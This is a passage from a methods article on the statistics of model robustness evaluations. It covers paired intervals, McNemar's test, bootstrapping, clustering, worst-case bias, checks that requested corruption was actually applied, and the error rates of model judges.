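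The records should also link each clean answer to its damaged counterpart. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort such pairs into five groups: right both times, newly wrong, newly right, the same wrong answer twice, and two different wrong answers. Totals alone don't show how many pairs fall into each group. If a paper reported only that A got 900 of 1,000 questions right when clean and 720 when degraded, A could have kept from 620 to 720 of its correct answers, a kept-correct rate between 0.69 and 0.80.

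Linked records can also help decide which images to test under real conditions. Wei and colleagues tested 44 image classifiers on photographs with simulated damage, then on the same photographs recaptured from a screen or a print. They ranked the images by the average probability that a classifier gave the right label under simulated damage. The fifth with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mild screen captures and 45% of the failures on mild print captures. Ranking by confidence on the clean image instead put 58% and 36% of these failures in the riskiest fifth.

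### An interval for the drop

Model A loses 210 correct answers and gains 30 on 1,000 questions, a drop of 18 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is:

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ N) ÷ N

For A, the standard error is √(240 − 32.4) ÷ 1,000, or 1.44 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points, so the true drop plausibly lies between 15.2 and 20.8 points. With 200 questions in the same proportions (42 lost and 6 gained), the interval is ±6.3 points.

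Treating the clean and degraded scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give an interval of plus or minus 3.3 for the 1,000 questions. The paired interval is narrower because the same questions tend to be easy or hard in both conditions.

The flip rates in VLM-RobustBench allow the same calculation. At low severity on MMBench, an average of 1.79% of answers change from right to wrong, and 1.05% change from wrong to right. With 869 questions, a typical drop in accuracy has an interval of about plus or minus 1.1 points. That margin is larger than the one-point limit below which Saxena and colleagues call a condition benign, so many conditions near the limit could fall on either side of it with a different set of questions.

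The intervals are wider on MMMU-Pro, and the number of questions there is uncertain. Saxena and colleagues give it as 532, but no whole number of correct answers out of 532 produces clean scores of 31.5%, 33.0% or 42.0%. All nine published clean scores are possible with 324 questions. If 324 is right, a typical low-severity drop has an interval of about ±2.1 points, and Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain of 7.1 points represents 23 questions instead of 38.

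### McNemar's test and the bootstrap

McNemar's test checks whether a drop could be due to chance. It uses only the questions whose correctness changed and calculates how likely their split between losses and gains would be if the two were equally likely. The 23% probability given earlier for one of Falcon2-VLM's gains on Bench-C came from this test. For Model A's split of 210 to 30, the probability is practically zero.

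The test can also expose mistakes in a benchmark. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a text-only language model with retrieved passages. In an earlier version of the study, 14 answers changed from right to wrong under a supposedly clean condition, and only one changed from wrong to right. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. The cause was a programming error that had corrupted one passage in every "clean" case. In the corrected version, two runs with identical prompts gave word-for-word the same reply 88.4% of the time and produced 115 and 114 correct answers.

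A bootstrap gives an interval for the ratio, which McNemar's test does not. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's clean and degraded results together. It then recalculates the ratio and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these ratios form the interval, which would be about 0.77 to 0.83 for Model A and 0.87 to 0.93 for Model B.

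With 200 questions, the intervals would widen to about 0.73–0.87 and 0.83–0.97. They overlap, but the models may still differ. If the models' answers are independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.10 ± 0.095, which just excludes zero. A bootstrap that draws the same questions for both models gives an interval for the difference without assuming independence.

Comparing kept-correct rates between models needs care because each rate is calculated over that model's own set of correct answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests models on the Spanish medical residency exam, uses Fisher's exact test to compare such rates. That test treats the two sets as separate, although they usually share many questions. Bootstrapping over all the questions preserves the overlap.

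Questions about the same image also tend to succeed or fail together. If A's 1,000 questions came from 250 charts, and all four questions on a chart always changed in the same way, the test would contain only 250 independent observations and the interval would be plus or minus 5.6 points instead of 2.8. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) accounts for them by resampling whole images, with all their questions, in its bootstrap. Damaged copies of an image should be grouped in the same way, because 15 damaged versions of one chart are not 15 independent observations.

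### The worst of many conditions

The largest of many measured drops, like the lowest retention rate, is partly due to chance, so it tends to overstate the damage. If none of 133 conditions had any effect and their errors were independent, the largest apparent drop would still average about 2.6 standard errors. With the standard errors typical of low-severity conditions in VLM-RobustBench, that would be 1.5 points on MMBench and 2.9 points on 324 MMMU-Pro questions. The actual overstatement is probably smaller because all the conditions share the same questions and clean run, so their errors are correlated.

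The bias is negligible when one condition is far worse than the rest, as high-severity upsampling is for most models on MMBench. It matters more when several conditions are nearly tied. If ten kinds of damage each truly lowered Model A's score by 18 points, and the measurement errors were independent, the largest measured drop would average about 20 points.

A team can avoid this bias by choosing the worst condition on half of the questions and measuring its drop on the other half. The choice doesn't inflate the second measurement, though the measured drop may be slightly smaller than the true worst case if the team chose the wrong condition.

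Testing every condition separately creates a similar problem, because at the usual 5% threshold about seven of 133 harmless conditions would appear to have an effect. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes corrections for multiple tests, along with paired and grouped intervals.

Random filters add another source of error. Saxena and colleagues used one fixed noise pattern per image, so their results don't show how much the score would change with a different pattern of the same strength. Averaging over several patterns would show this.

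### Requested and applied damage

A benchmark can fail to apply the corruption it specifies. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three retrieved passages for each question and set a program to corrupt none, one, two or three of them. The program swapped names, changed numbers or inserted a "not", but it could alter a passage only if the passage contained something suitable to change. It altered all three passages in only 6% of cases when set to change numbers, and in 37% when set to insert negations.

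The next table groups the replies by how many passages the program actually changed. The fooled rate is the share of originally correct answers that were no longer correct after the corruption attempt. All figures are percentages.

| Passages changed | Fooled rate | Reply contains the false value | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
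| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

Grouping by the requested number would have mixed unchanged passages into every row and hidden much of this rise. In the first row, the program failed to corrupt the text, so the model received the original passages and almost all of its correct answers stayed correct.

"Fooled" is too strong a word for the last row, because the model abstained in many of those replies. But abstaining doesn't prove that a model rejected the false text. In 57.6% of the replies that contained a false value, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

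The rise can't be attributed to the amount of corruption alone, because the rows contain different mixes of questions. The model abstained 31.3% of the time in the first row but only 12.2% in a separate test of all the questions with clean passages. The text was unaltered in both cases, so the first row must contain a larger share of questions on which the model tends to abstain. The study also has only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for the 72.0% runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

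Image filters can fail in the same way. A colour filter barely changes a black-and-white scan, a blurred patch may miss the label the question is about, and a provider's resizing may remove fine noise before the model receives the image. If the filter worked as intended on only 600 of Model A's 1,000 images, the 18-point drop would combine a 30-point drop on those images with no drop on the rest.

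Researchers should measure how much the image has changed after resizing, as close to the model's input as they can get, and check whether the change affects the evidence needed for the answer. They also need a control that passes every image through the same software with the filter strength set to zero. Results for all images and for only those that changed are both useful, since the changed images may come with unusual questions.

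### Errors by model judges

A model that grades open-ended replies also adds measurement error. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They introduced errors, such as a wrong colour or an extra object, into good answers to questions about images and into images generated from text prompts. This produced more than 4,000 altered examples, which people checked.

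The table gives the range over the four judges for answers about images.

| Method | What counts as a miss | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, with no detailed criteria | The score stays the same | 32–44% |
| Score one answer on separate criteria | All relevant scores stay the same | 25–33% |
| Score an answer against a correct reference | The flawed answer gets full marks | 15–22% |
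| Choose the better of two answers on separate criteria | The judge doesn't choose only the good answer | 12–16% |

Khan and colleagues recommend choosing between two answers, but that is a risky way to compare clean and damaged replies. When the two versions differed only in harmless ways, such as wording, the judges still preferred one in 78% to 88% of cases. A resistance rate needs a verdict on whether each reply is correct, so scoring against a reference is a better fit. (The rows also define a miss differently, so their gaps are only approximate.)

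The judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanations without reflecting it in their scores, but reading the explanations caught only a few more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was generally the best at choosing between answers, but it had also written the original answers and the flawed versions, which may have helped it.

A lenient judge makes models look more resistant. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Model A's clean accuracy would appear to be 92% and its degraded accuracy 77.6%, a resistance rate of 0.84 instead of 0.80. If people grade a sample of the replies, the team can estimate both error rates and correct the accuracy:

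corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected)

For the degraded images, this gives (0.776 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.72. The human sample has to cover clean and damaged conditions separately, because damage may produce mistakes that are harder to notice. The judge should also work from the clean image or a checked reference answer, since it might otherwise misread the same blurred label that the model misread.

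Judges' scores also vary between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, rejudging the same recorded work changed one model's success rate by up to 1.9 points.

### What a published result should state

- the number of questions and distinct images, and how many replies the score leaves out
- the model version, full prompt, decoding settings and image resizing
- the formula for the resistance rate, with clean accuracy, accuracy in every condition and the no-image baseline
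- how many answers became wrong, became right or stayed the same, with abstentions and unreadable replies counted separately
- the result of a repeated clean run
- a 95% interval, and whether it treats questions or whole images as independent
- every condition tested, and whether separate questions confirmed the worst one
- the damage requested and the damage that reached the model
- the judge's error rates against human graders, for clean and damaged inputs separately
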